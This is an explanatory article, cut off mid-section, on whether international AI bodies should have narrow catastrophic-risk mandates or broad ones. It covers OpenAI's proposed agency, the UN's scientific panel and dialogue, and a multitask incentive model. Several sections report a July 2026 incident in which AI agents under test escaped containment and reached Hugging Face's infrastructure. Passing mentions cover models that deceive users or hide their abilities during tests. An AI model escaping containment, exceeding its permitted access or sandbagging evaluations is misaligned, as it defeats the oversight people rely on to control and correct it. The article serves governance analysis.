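# Narrow catastrophic-risk mandates and broad AI mandates for international bodies

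## The question and the bodies it concerns

Governments, companies and researchers have proposed several international bodies for artificial intelligence (AI), but they disagree about how much one body should cover. One option is a body that deals only with catastrophe, meaning AI systems that escape human control or help someone kill people on a very large scale. The other is a body for AI as a whole, which would also cover bias, jobs, human rights and poorer countries' access to the technology. The choice may affect how well the body focuses, who can sway its decisions, which states join, who pays, and whose approval it can claim.

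In September 2026, 128 of the 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly's general debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September 2026, the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems. Neither organ has decided what kind of body, if any, should follow.

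### The terms

A body's mandate is what its founders authorise and instruct it to do, and its scope is the range of issues the mandate covers. Scope is separate from the body's powers and membership. For example, two bodies could both deal only with AI-assisted bioweapons, while one published a yearly report and the other sent inspectors into laboratories. A narrow mandate covers only loss of control and mass-casualty risk from AI, while a broad mandate covers AI issues generally, including those risks.

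Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people find control hard or impossible to regain. The UN's scientific panel on AI found in July 2026 that reliable methods for keeping highly autonomous systems under control are lacking, as Rudaw reported. Later that month, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel called the incident "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing control, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

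Mass-casualty risk is the risk that AI helps cause deaths on a very large scale, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. France gave this kind of risk as one reason for the Security Council meeting. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it argued that AI gives more people access to dual-use expertise (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses) in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. In such cases a person intends harm and AI assists, whereas loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm. GDN Online reported that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, spoke of catastrophic harm by AI "either on its own or due to malicious users", which covers both risks.

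Much of the debate uses the stricter notion of existential risk, which means human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. A man-made pandemic that killed fifty million people would fall under a narrow mandate without being existential.

### OpenAI's agency for superintelligence

The narrow option entered public debate on 22 May 2023 with *Governance of superintelligence*, a short OpenAI post by three of its founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. By superintelligence they meant future systems far more capable than even artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work). They thought AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years, and they argued that such powerful technology needs special treatment. Their model for an international body was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA),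 the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate.

Any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power, would come under an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and place restrictions on deployment and security. The three founders imagined that companies would first adopt some of the rules voluntarily, individual countries would then impose them, and the authority might come later.

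OpenAI's founders proposed limiting the agency's work both by issue and by system. The agency should "focus on reducing existential risk" and leave matters such as what an AI may say to individual countries. Companies and open-source projects should also be free to build models below the threshold without licences or audits, because the founders thought the risks of 2023's systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies. An agency could adopt either limit alone. It could police every sort of harm, including bias, from only the few largest models, or only catastrophic harm from models of any size. OpenAI wanted both limits, and warned that applying similar standards to much weaker technology would dilute the focus on the strongest systems.

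The post offers little argument here. It gives speech as an example of an issue to leave out, but no test for sorting other issues and no account of who would decide where the threshold lies. The founders also wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds and defaults of AI systems, though they admitted that they did not know how to design a mechanism for it. That task is about as broad as any in AI governance, so their plan would need another forum beside the narrow agency.

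### The UN's panel and dialogue

A broad AI mandate already exists in advisory form. In September 2024, the UN General Assembly decided in principle, in the Global Digital Compact, to create a scientific panel and a regular intergovernmental discussion on AI. It settled the details in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which member states adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to the Assembly's record.

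The first of the two, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing country. The Panel's task is to assess existing research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI and issue one summary report a year. It may also issue shorter thematic briefs.

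The Panel presents that report at the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments and other interested parties. The Dialogue's stated purpose is to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets, and to close digital divides between and within countries. In the resolution the UN General Assembly listed seven matters for it to discuss:

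- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems;
- gaps in capacity, including developing countries' access to AI applications, high-performance computing and skills;
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI;
- how well different approaches to governing AI fit together;
- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and human oversight, in line with international law;
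- open-source software, open data and open AI models.

Neither loss of control nor mass casualties appears there by name. Both could be covered, most easily under safe systems or human oversight, but the text gives them no priority over the other topics. The Panel's preliminary report of July 2026 is similarly broad, with themes ranging from the economy to child safety (UN News, 2026).

Both bodies have broad mandates, but the resolution and their activities "are limited to the non-military domain". Negotiators made this limit firmer in successive drafts. In the second revision of June 2025, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the phrase "non-military domain" appeared only in a description of the Global Digital Compact. In the next United Nations draft, negotiators wrote that the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI and does not address military development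 or use, and in the final text they changed "focuses on" to "limited to".

The exclusion removes some of the risks that a narrow mandate would cover. On a plain reading, the Panel could not assess the risk that a state's autonomous weapons would malfunction and kill thousands of civilians, even though that would be a mass-casualty event caused by AI. Other forums deal with military AI. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, point to a separate group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached an understanding in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Civilian and military AI are also hard to separate in practice. Johnson's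 *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned at the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, that AI chips designed for civilian use are moving to the battlefield.

Both bodies can only advise. The Panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and its *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political". The Dialogue ends with a summary by its co-chairs. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, will also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

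### No inspectorate yet

As of late November 2026, no international body appears to have the power to compel an inspection of a frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable AI systems. Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, went further in a July opinion piece, writing that no multilateral body even has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work. Government institutes in Britain and the United States do test frontier models, but under voluntary agreements with the companies. The nearest exception is the European Union, whose AI Act places binding duties on developers, but the Union is a regional body and the Act applies only within its jurisdiction.

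This makes it risky to compare OpenAI's proposal directly with the UN's bodies. OpenAI described an agency with a narrow scope and strong powers, while the UN built bodies with a broad scope and hardly any powers. If the agency looks more capable of preventing a catastrophe, the reason may be its inspectors rather than its narrow scope. A fair test of scope would compare bodies that have the same powers but different scopes, and there are few such pairs among present-day AI bodies.

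States agreed to one new organisation in 2026, with a broad mandate. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation, AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reported. China proposed the organisation and will host it. By November it had 38 founding members, and China was the first of them to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). It was not yet fully operational. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* lists its tasks, which do not include inspection: to help members exchange experience and technology, align national strategies, run joint research and teaching projects, and bring AI into industry and medicine.

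The proposals that come closest to a narrow mandate followed the Hugging Face incident. In September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for control of frontier AI models (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). They asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. This body resembles OpenAI's agency, including in its use of thresholds, although the signatories added that AI must not widen the gap between nations that benefit from it and those that don't. The United States and China did not sign. By the end of October, more than 30 leaders had backed the call, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

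On 13 October, about 400 scientists called for a more limited international body. It would set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious security incidents, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. This proposal only partly overlaps with a narrow catastrophic-risk mandate, because a cyberattack need not kill anyone.

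Guterres's proposal is harder to place. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he asked member states to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent, credible oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. The framework would include coordinated testing, minimum transparency and independent evaluation of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. Those are tasks for a specialist inspectorate. But at the same summit he also proposed a fund to build AI capacity in countries that lack it and repeated his call for a ban on autonomous weapons. He has not said which organisation would provide the oversight, and the summit did not aim at a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. The General Assembly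 has scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December.

Other initiatives created channels for talks without creating a new body. In September, the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, several governments and AI companies endorsed a French-led declaration on early warning of serious incidents. The declaration is non-binding, as Global News stressed in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*

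### Scope and centralisation

People often slide from the question of scope into a different one, whether AI governance should be centralised. Scope is how many issues a given body covers. Centralisation is how much of the whole business of governing AI sits in a single body. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review that covers 49 proposals for new bodies, keeps the two apart. It lists as one open question whether an institution should combine several functions under a dual mandate, as the IAEA does. It lists as another whether an institution should be tightly centralised or should steer the work of many other organisations. The answers can combine in any way:

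| | One body holds most of the authority | Several bodies share it |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow mandate** | OpenAI's agency, for all projects above the threshold | One body writes safety standards and another verifies them |
| **Broad mandate** | A single world organisation for AI (none exists) | The UN's Panel and Dialogue, beside the World AI Cooperation Organisation and older UN agencies |

The arrangement in the upper right-hand cell is under discussion. When Singapore's foreign minister proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards in September, he pointed to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, for technical standards, and to the IAEA for verification. Biometric Update notes that these are separate jobs for different institutions. Scholars have proposed similar divisions of labour. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2024)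 sorts the necessary functions into four institutional models, including a commission to build expert consensus. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines an inspectorate for AI with national regulation, a counterpart to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and a partnership of US allies and companies.

The UN's arrangement shows that a body can have a very broad mandate but almost no control. In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly encouraged other UN agencies to consider the work of the Panel and the Dialogue, each within its own mandate, but did not transfer authority from any of them.

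The questions should be kept separate because some common objections apply to only one of them. A government that fears a world regulator for AI has reason to oppose OpenAI's proposed agency as much as one with a broad mandate, since either could overrule it on the systems it cares about most. The government objects to concentrated power, so a narrower mandate would only partly address its concern.

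## What makes a mandate narrow or broad

People may call an international AI body "narrow" because it covers few issues, deals with few kinds of AI system, performs few functions (studying AI, say, but not inspecting companies), or has few members. The dispute between catastrophic-risk mandates and broad ones concerns only the range of issues, and a body that covers few issues can still be broad in the other three ways.

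### Issues, systems, functions and members

*Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (Bayer, 2025) describes a body, launched by the European Union, that would try only to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. It would leave out privacy, bias and market regulation because Bayer sees little prospect of global agreement on them. Its powers would still be considerable. Companies offer many of their strongest models through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send requests to a model on the company's servers. The organisation would keep a central registry of the APIs that lead to high-risk models, and could remove an operator from the registry or revoke its access keys for breaking the rules. A rapid-response unit could convene within hours. States, companies, researchers and civil society would all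 have seats in the organisation.

The registry could take the organisation beyond its limit on issues. Bayer models the registry on companies' existing terms of use, which forbid military, surveillance and disinformation uses, and also wants it to ensure the "ethical use" of frontier systems. If the registry enforced similar terms, the organisation would soon be ruling on surveillance and disinformation, most of which is not catastrophic.

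The Commission on Frontier AI, one of the four bodies described in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, would have a mandate that is narrow in systems and function but broad in subject matter. It would look only at advanced systems, and its one function would be to establish what experts agree on. Its subjects would include dangerous capabilities, AI's use in sustainable development, the effect of regulation on innovation, and who gets the benefits of AI.

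A body's function does not determine which issues it covers. *International AI Institutions* sorts proposals by seven functions, including scientific consensus, enforcement, emergency response and the distribution of benefits. An emergency-response body could deal with runaway AI agents, a stock-market crash caused by trading software, or a flood of fake videos before an election. A body with a small membership can also have a broad agenda. The G7's few members can discuss any AI issue they like.

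### Where the main proposals fall

In *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026), who both worked with the UN's earlier advisory body on AI, argue for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency with a much broader mandate than Bayer's organisation. They say it is needed because AI is advancing faster than legislation, national rules are diverging, companies resist outside scrutiny, and a few countries may take most of the gains. The agency would maintain a shared evidence base, support common standards for safety tests and incident reports, help governments learn to regulate, and give them a trusted place to exchange information on frontier risks. It would have weaker powers than Bayer's organisation and would not license every model.

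China's World AI Cooperation Organization also has a broad mandate, with one large exclusion. Anna Sytnik's *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026) points out that the founding agreement limits it to civilian AI. Its aims include safety, international cooperation and narrowing the digital divide. RCC, a regional grouping of communications authorities, lists the organization's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software.

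The organisation is open to all states. Each member has one vote on its council, which decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. At least seven states joined the original signatories on 31 July, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, according to Fudan University (2026). In September, Sytnik noted that none of the founders belonged to the G7 or the European Union, and that many had yet to ratify. China has accepted the agreement, and Russia has since done so too. It is unclear whether the agreement is in force. Клерк.ру says it took effect on 26 November 2026, but that is also the date Russia's decree took effect.

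The table lists these bodies roughly by how many issues they cover, from fewest to most. It includes the other three bodies from *International Institutions for Advanced AI*: an AI Safety Project modeled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory; an Advanced AI Governance Organization; and a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would bring AI to societies that the market serves badly.

| Body | Issues | AI systems | Functions | Members |
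|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayer's organisation | Catastrophe from misuse or loss of control | Frontier systems | Registry of APIs, safety principles, emergency response | States, companies, researchers, civil society |
| AI Safety Project | Technical causes of accidents and misuse | Advanced systems | Research | A few concerned governments and laboratories at first, more later |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Access to AI, perhaps also safety | Cutting-edge systems | Acquiring, developing and distributing AI | States and companies, perhaps without states likely to misuse AI |
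| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Global accident and misuse risks, and clashes between national rules | Advanced systems | Standards, help in applying them, perhaps monitoring | States, perhaps with others |
| Commission on Frontier AI | Opportunities and risks in general | Advanced systems | Building scientific consensus | States, with experts from many regions |
| International Artificial Intelligence Agency | Catastrophe, jobs, accountability, fair shares of the benefits | No stated limit | Evidence, standards, training of regulators, exchange of information | A coalition of willing states and others at first |
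| World AI Cooperation Organization | Access, development, safety, ethics | Civilian AI | Technical standards, joint projects, training | Open to all states, with 38 founders |

The Collaborative does not fit the scale well, because it would cover few issues but its main one is access, which a narrow mandate leaves out. The Governance Organization's mandate is almost narrow, but part of its purpose is to spare companies from dealing with conflicting national rules.

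### Hard cases

Proposed mandates would be less clear-cut in practice than they look in a table, because it is not always obvious what counts as loss of control or mass-casualty risk.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Nobody died, so a body that dealt only with casualties would have had no reason to intervene. A body that also covered loss of control would have a stronger case, but still a disputable one, because the agents acted outside OpenAI's control but an escape that the developer can end is not a full loss of control. A sensible narrow body would treat the incident as a precursor. It would ask for the agents' logs, work out how the containment failed, warn other developers and check whether they relied on the same safeguards. To do so, it would need a mandate that covered events that could have led to a loss of control, as well as loss of control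 itself. It could leave compensation and any criminal charges to national courts.

AI help with a pathogen is a much easier case for a narrow body, provided that the help is real. A model's ability to answer biology questions is only weak evidence of that. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, cite the researcher Righetti's point that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be unable to help a non-expert make a weapon. Righetti suggests, as a hypothetical example, a randomised controlled trial of whether non-experts could make one. A narrow body could commission safe versions of such trials, share the results with health and security authorities, and set safeguards for models that gave substantial help. However, if its rules covered only systems that used a certain amount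 of computing power, they might miss a small model that a laboratory built only for biology.

Suppose that hospitals in several countries use an AI system to decide which emergency patients to treat first, and that it underrates the symptoms of one ethnic group. If it causes ten extra deaths a year in each of 200 hospitals, 10,000 people will die in five years, more than three times the toll of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Yet nobody lost control of the system or used it as a weapon, and no single event killed many people. A mandate based on the number of deaths, regardless of their cause or pace, would cover this case, but Bayer's organisation would exclude it as a matter of bias.

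Most narrow bodies would probably refer the triage system to health regulators. The best reason is that regulators can notice the pattern, withdraw the system and prevent further deaths, whereas they cannot recall a virus once it spreads. But this reason is weaker in countries whose regulators lack the data and staff to notice it.

A narrow mandate, as defined here, leaves out seizures of power, even though a permanent world dictatorship could count as an existential catastrophe. For example, a president might use AI to watch opponents, replace officers who might refuse orders with obedient machines, and cancel elections. The AI would stay under firm control throughout, and the coup might be bloodless. A narrow body could still help while auditing models for other purposes, for example by checking whether a developer had secretly trained one to obey a single person. To go further, it would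 have to judge how its own member governments use their power.

Mass unemployment falls outside a narrow mandate. Scholefield and colleagues leave labour-market risks out of their review of safety agreements, along with environmental harm and global inequality, because the proposals they discuss do not directly apply to these problems. Chesterman and Hall, by contrast, think that a labour-market rupture could be the first AI crisis. A narrow body would do little about unemployment beyond giving other organisations its forecasts of AI capabilities. To keep unemployment out of the mandate, the founders would need to require a fairly direct route from the AI system to the deaths, a requirement the triage system would still meet. Otherwise, someone could argue that long unemployment shortens lives and that enough of it would kill on a very large scale, and counting such indirect deaths would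 bring in most of economic policy.

Military AI fits the subject of a narrow mandate, but governments may still exclude it. An AI system that mistakes a harmless radar signal for a missile attack and recommends a nuclear launch is a clear mass-casualty risk. Neither the UN's Panel nor the World AI Cooperation Organization could address it, since both deal only with civilian AI. According to *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, states may hesitate to join stricter agreements of this sort because they fear that others will cheat in secret and that inspectors will expose state secrets to rivals. A narrow body would probably have to start with civilian models, including those that armed forces also buy, and would therefore miss a large part of the risk it was set up to reduce.

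### Whether a line exists

Several of these cases differ from catastrophe only in degree. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that no sharp boundary separates catastrophic harms from other harms. They would count any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety, not only work on catastrophes from future systems. They are writing about a field of research rather than the mandate of an international body, but much of their argument applies to both.

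One argument for a broad mandate is that catastrophic and lesser harms can share causes and remedies. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained both kinds of text. Research on how models work inside, or on how to stop users from bypassing their safeguards, is useful against harms of any size. Some catastrophes are also larger versions of familiar harms, so people who already study how AI distorts elections know a good deal about how it might permanently deprive citizens of political power.

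Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that projects should compete on how much harm they are likely to prevent. They argue that a rule favouring work on catastrophic risks is unnecessary if that work does the most good, and diverts effort from better work if, as they suspect, it doesn't. They add that the rule would keep experts on present harms out of political discussions and could help companies profess concern for safety while resisting effective regulation.

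The argument is strong for research but weaker for mandates, because it can be useful to draw a line between harms that differ only by degree. The law treats people as adults at 18, for example, though they mature gradually. The appeal to merit also assumes that someone ranks projects by the harm they prevent, whereas governments set an international body's priorities by bargaining. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also draw a line of their own, placing much work on justice, legitimacy and human flourishing outside AI safety because it does not aim to reduce harm. Their argument therefore supports a mandate over all harms from AI, which is still narrower than the UN's mandate because the UN also covers development goals and digital divides.

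Founders who want to set a boundary on a mandate can use a rough threshold, such as a number of deaths, a level of capability or an amount of computing power.

A threshold based on deaths can separate one issue from another. If it were set at 10,000 deaths a year, a triage system that caused 2,000 a year would fall below it. But a body meant to prevent disasters has to act on forecasts, and experts disagree widely about the worst AI risks, including whether extinction is possible.

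Defining a mandate by capability levels lets a body act before anyone dies, but the mandate's scope depends on which capabilities are chosen. Scholefield and colleagues quote a list of dangerous capabilities that includes cyberattacks, acquiring weapons, self-proliferation (a system spreading copies of itself), persuasion and political strategy. Testing for the last two would soon lead a body to discuss elections. The tests are also immature. Rewording a prompt can change the result considerably, and Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

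Computing power is the easiest of these to measure. Developers can count the floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic calculations, that they use to train a model, and models trained with more FLOP tend to be more capable. But proposals set very different thresholds for the models they would cover. In the review by Scholefield and colleagues, the thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference, with others at 10²³ and 10²⁴. The two lowest thresholds would cover a model that took 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, but the others would not.

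A fixed threshold also goes out of date, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computation. One draft treaty would therefore have its parties review the threshold at least once a year, and two researchers suggest revising such thresholds as often as every couple of months. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* observes, about drawing any such line, that last year's frontier models are already outdated and widely available.

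A more basic problem with using computing power to limit a mandate is that it determines which systems a body covers, but not which issues. Once a model exceeds the threshold, the body still has to decide whether to examine it for bias as well as for help with bioweapons. Thresholds do answer the claim that no workable line is possible, but computing power, the easiest one to measure, doesn't separate a narrow mandate from a broad one.

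### Errors in either direction

If founders define the mandate too narrowly, the body will miss precursors to catastrophe. A body that could act only after mass deaths or an irreversible escape would have had to ignore the Hugging Face incident. It might also overlook evidence from ordinary failures. If a model's filters fail to stop hate speech, the same weakness may let through instructions for a weapon, and discovering the weakness through hate speech does less harm.

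If drafters define a catastrophic-risk mandate too loosely, it can cover almost every AI issue, because almost every issue contributes to catastrophe by some route. Unemployment could lead to unrest, and unrest to war. Misinformation could make people refuse a vaccine during a pandemic. Unequal access to chips could intensify rivalry between states, which might then cut corners on safety. Each of these chains is plausible, and a mandate over "anything that raises the risk" would let any government put its own priority on the agenda.

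How much each error matters depends on what the body can do. Investigating a case that turns out to be irrelevant takes some staff time, while failing to investigate could mean missing the only warning of a disaster. If the body can halt a model or cut off access to it, a loose boundary is much more dangerous, because it gives the body authority over disputes its members never agreed to hand over. Founders could therefore give the body a wider mandate to investigate than to forbid. It could then examine an escape like the one in July without proof that control was lost for good, and tell health regulators about a deadly triage system without having the power to ban it.

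## Focus: whether fewer tasks mean better work on catastrophe

Supporters of narrow mandates fear that a body with many issues to deal with will neglect catastrophe. OpenAI's founders had a similar worry about covering too many AI systems. Applied to issues, the argument runs as follows:

1. A body has limited staff, money and attention from its leaders.
2. Whatever it spends on one issue, it cannot spend on another.
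3. Everyday harms, such as biased hiring software, have constituencies that constantly press for action, and people can see when the body helps. When the body prevents a catastrophe, nothing happens, so it has nothing to show.
4. The people who run the body put more effort into work that wins them support.
5. So a broad body will do less about catastrophe than a narrow body with the same resources.

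Suppose one team gets a bank to correct a lending model that wrongly refused loans to 30,000 women, and another gets a developer to fix a weakness that would have let someone use a chatbot to design a virus. The first team will have a much easier case to make in the next budget discussion, because it can show its funders the women who now have loans. The second team can't prove that anyone would have exploited the weakness, and it may have to keep the details secret.

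The third premise is generally true but has exceptions. Some everyday harms are hard to see, such as a gradual loss of trust in the news. Catastrophic risks can also gain political support quickly, as when more than 30 leaders backed the call for control of frontier models after the Hugging Face incident. But that support followed an alarming event, whereas people who lose jobs or are denied loans because of AI have a reason to complain every year.

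The fifth step compares bodies with the same resources, but a broad body might attract more money. If it had three times the narrow body's budget and spent half of it on catastrophe, it would spend more on catastrophe than the narrow body could.

A narrow mandate also doesn't guarantee focus, because the body could spend its first years arguing over which catastrophes are plausible. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, argues that a single agency for all of AI would struggle because arms control, human rights and development need different policies and institutions. But he also thinks experts disagree too much about long-term AI risks for any organisation to agree on priorities easily. Five countries voted against a non-binding UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and eight abstained, even though the subject is fairly well defined.

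### A model with two tasks

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when an employer gives someone several tasks and can measure some of them better than others. In one of their examples, a school pays teachers according to pupils' test scores, and the teachers may then spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

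In the model, an agent divides effort between tasks and finds the work burdensome. The employer sees only imperfect signs of that effort and bases part of the agent's pay on them. The less reliable the signs, the more the agent's income depends on luck, and a cautious agent wants extra pay for that risk. This makes strong rewards for hard-to-measure work expensive. For an international body, the employer is its member states, the agent is its secretariat, and the rewards are budgets, praise and reappointment.

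Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly assume that the agent's cost depends only on total effort, however the agent divides it. A small example shows how much follows from this. Let e₁ be effort on everyday harms and e₂ effort on catastrophe. Each unit of e₁ earns the secretariat 9 points of support, and each unit of e₂ earns 6. The secretariat chooses its effort to maximise

9e₁ + 6e₂ − ½(e₁ + e₂)².

The secretariat adds effort until one more unit would cost as much as it earns, which with this cost function happens at 9 units in total. If all 9 go to everyday harms, the secretariat earns 81 points at a cost of 40.5, leaving 40.5. Moving one unit to catastrophe keeps the cost the same but loses 9 points and gains only 6, leaving 37.5. Each further unit moved would lose another 3 points, so the secretariat does no work on catastrophe. Raising the reward for catastrophe work from 6 to 8 wouldn't change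 this, because everyday work would still earn more points. A narrow body that could work only on catastrophe would do 6 units.

The result changes if work on one task makes the other cheaper. For example, a team that has built software for testing models for bias may be able to reuse much of it for testing whether they deceive their users. To allow for this, let the cost be

½e₁² + ½e₂² + c·e₁e₂,

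where c is how much work on one task raises the cost of the other. When c is 1, this is the same cost as before. When c is 0, the tasks don't affect each other, and when c is negative, each makes the other cheaper. If c is −0.5, the secretariat adds effort until e₁ − ½e₂ = 9 and e₂ − ½e₁ = 6, which gives 16 units of everyday work and 14 of catastrophe work.

| How the tasks interact | c | Broad body: everyday harms | Broad body: catastrophe | Narrow body: catastrophe |
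|---|---|---|---|---|
| They compete fully | 1 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| They compete partly | 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| They are independent | 0 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| They help each other | −0.5 | 16 | 14 | 6 |

So a broad mandate can reduce work on catastrophe to nothing or more than double it, even though the rewards are the same in every row.

However, the last row assumes the body can grow. The broad body there does 30 units of work in total, while the narrow body does 6. Suppose a hiring freeze limits either body to 9 units. The broad body would then spend 5.5 units on everyday harms and only 3.5 on catastrophe, while the narrow body would still spend 6 on catastrophe. Shared tools make the work easier, but they don't help the work on catastrophe much if the body has no spare staff to use them. This matters for international organisations, which often can't hire more people even when there is more useful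 work to do.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer dividing many small tasks between two workers should give the easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other, even if the workers are equally able. Some catastrophic risks are easier to measure than some everyday harms, so this finding doesn't clearly favour a separate body for catastrophe. A body can count how often a model gives dangerous answers to a fixed set of biology questions, but it would find it much harder to measure whether chatbots are weakening people's ability to think for themselves.

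The same problem can arise inside a narrow body. If its members judge it by the number of models it tests, its staff may run many routine tests and neglect the slow work of finding out whether a model can recognise a test and hide its abilities. Under a narrow mandate, work on catastrophe no longer competes with work on bias and jobs, but easy work on catastrophe can still displace harder work on it.

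Besides separating the tasks, an employer in the model can weaken the rewards for the measurable one, for example by paying a fixed wage, or limit how much time the agent may spend on it. Member states could likewise stop judging a secretariat by its number of publications, or cap the share of its budget that goes to everyday issues.

### Studies of agencies with several purposes

The model cannot show how strongly tasks compete in real organisations. The closest evidence comes from research on government agencies and international organisations, though most of that research was not designed to study scope.

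Christopher Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* (2017) offers the best support for the focus argument. He compared US federal agencies using scores from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which the White House budget office used to grade federal programmes in the 2000s. Agencies that combined regulation with other work tended to score worse than those that only regulated and those that did not regulate at all. However, he measured breadth of function, as when one agency both regulates oil drilling and collects revenue from it. A body that regulated AI for both bias and bioweapons would have a single function covering two issues, so its performance might not suffer in the same way.

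Carrigan also studied the Minerals Management Service, the US agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Many critics blamed the spill on the agency's conflicting jobs of policing the industry and collecting money from it. Carrigan puts more weight on politicians' demand for oil production. If he is right, splitting the agency would not have made regulation much stricter, because the new safety regulator would have faced the same pressure from politicians.

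Eric Biber, a legal scholar, applied the multitask model to American agencies in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009). He argues that an agency with several goals tends to neglect those that are hard to measure and conflict with its main goal. For example, a forest agency can measure its timber sales far more easily than the health of the ecosystem it logs. The article relies on legal and historical cases, with no statistical sample or measure of scope. One of Biber's remedies is to let a second agency comment on the first one's decisions, or even regulate them. For AI, that would mean giving a specialist safety body a formal say in the work of a broader one.

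Quantitative studies of international organisations provide less evidence about scope. Ranjit Lall's *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017) covers 53 organisations and measures their performance largely through donor governments' official evaluations. Lall found that organisations performed better when they were free in practice from interference by individual states. They gained that freedom through alliances with outside groups, such as charities and companies, and through technically complex work that governments found hard to supervise. Formal rules didn't secure it. Lall did not set out to test whether organisations that handle fewer issues do better.

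His findings could support either kind of mandate. A narrow body might gain autonomy because testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities is highly technical and few diplomats could second-guess its work. A broad body could find more allies, since labour unions, human rights groups and development charities would have a stake in it.

Thomas Sommerer, Theresa Squatrito and colleagues studied 30 international organisations between 1980 and 2011 in *Decision-Making in International Organizations* (2022). They measured performance as yearly growth in policy output, and explained it by voting rules, the powers states delegate and outside groups' access. Their explanation does not include scope. Their measure would also be a poor test of focus, because an organisation can produce more decisions each year while neglecting the most important issue on its agenda.

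Carrigan's comparison therefore gives some reason to worry about mixed purposes, and Biber's cases make the mechanism plausible. But neither this work nor the two international studies show that a body with fewer issues prevents more disasters. That would be hard to show, because such disasters are rare and nobody can count the ones a body prevented.

### What the UN's first report covers

The UN's scientific panel on AI has a broad mandate, so it provides a more direct test of the focus argument, though a very small one. If the argument is right, the panel's first report, from July 2026, should contain little about loss of control and mass casualties.

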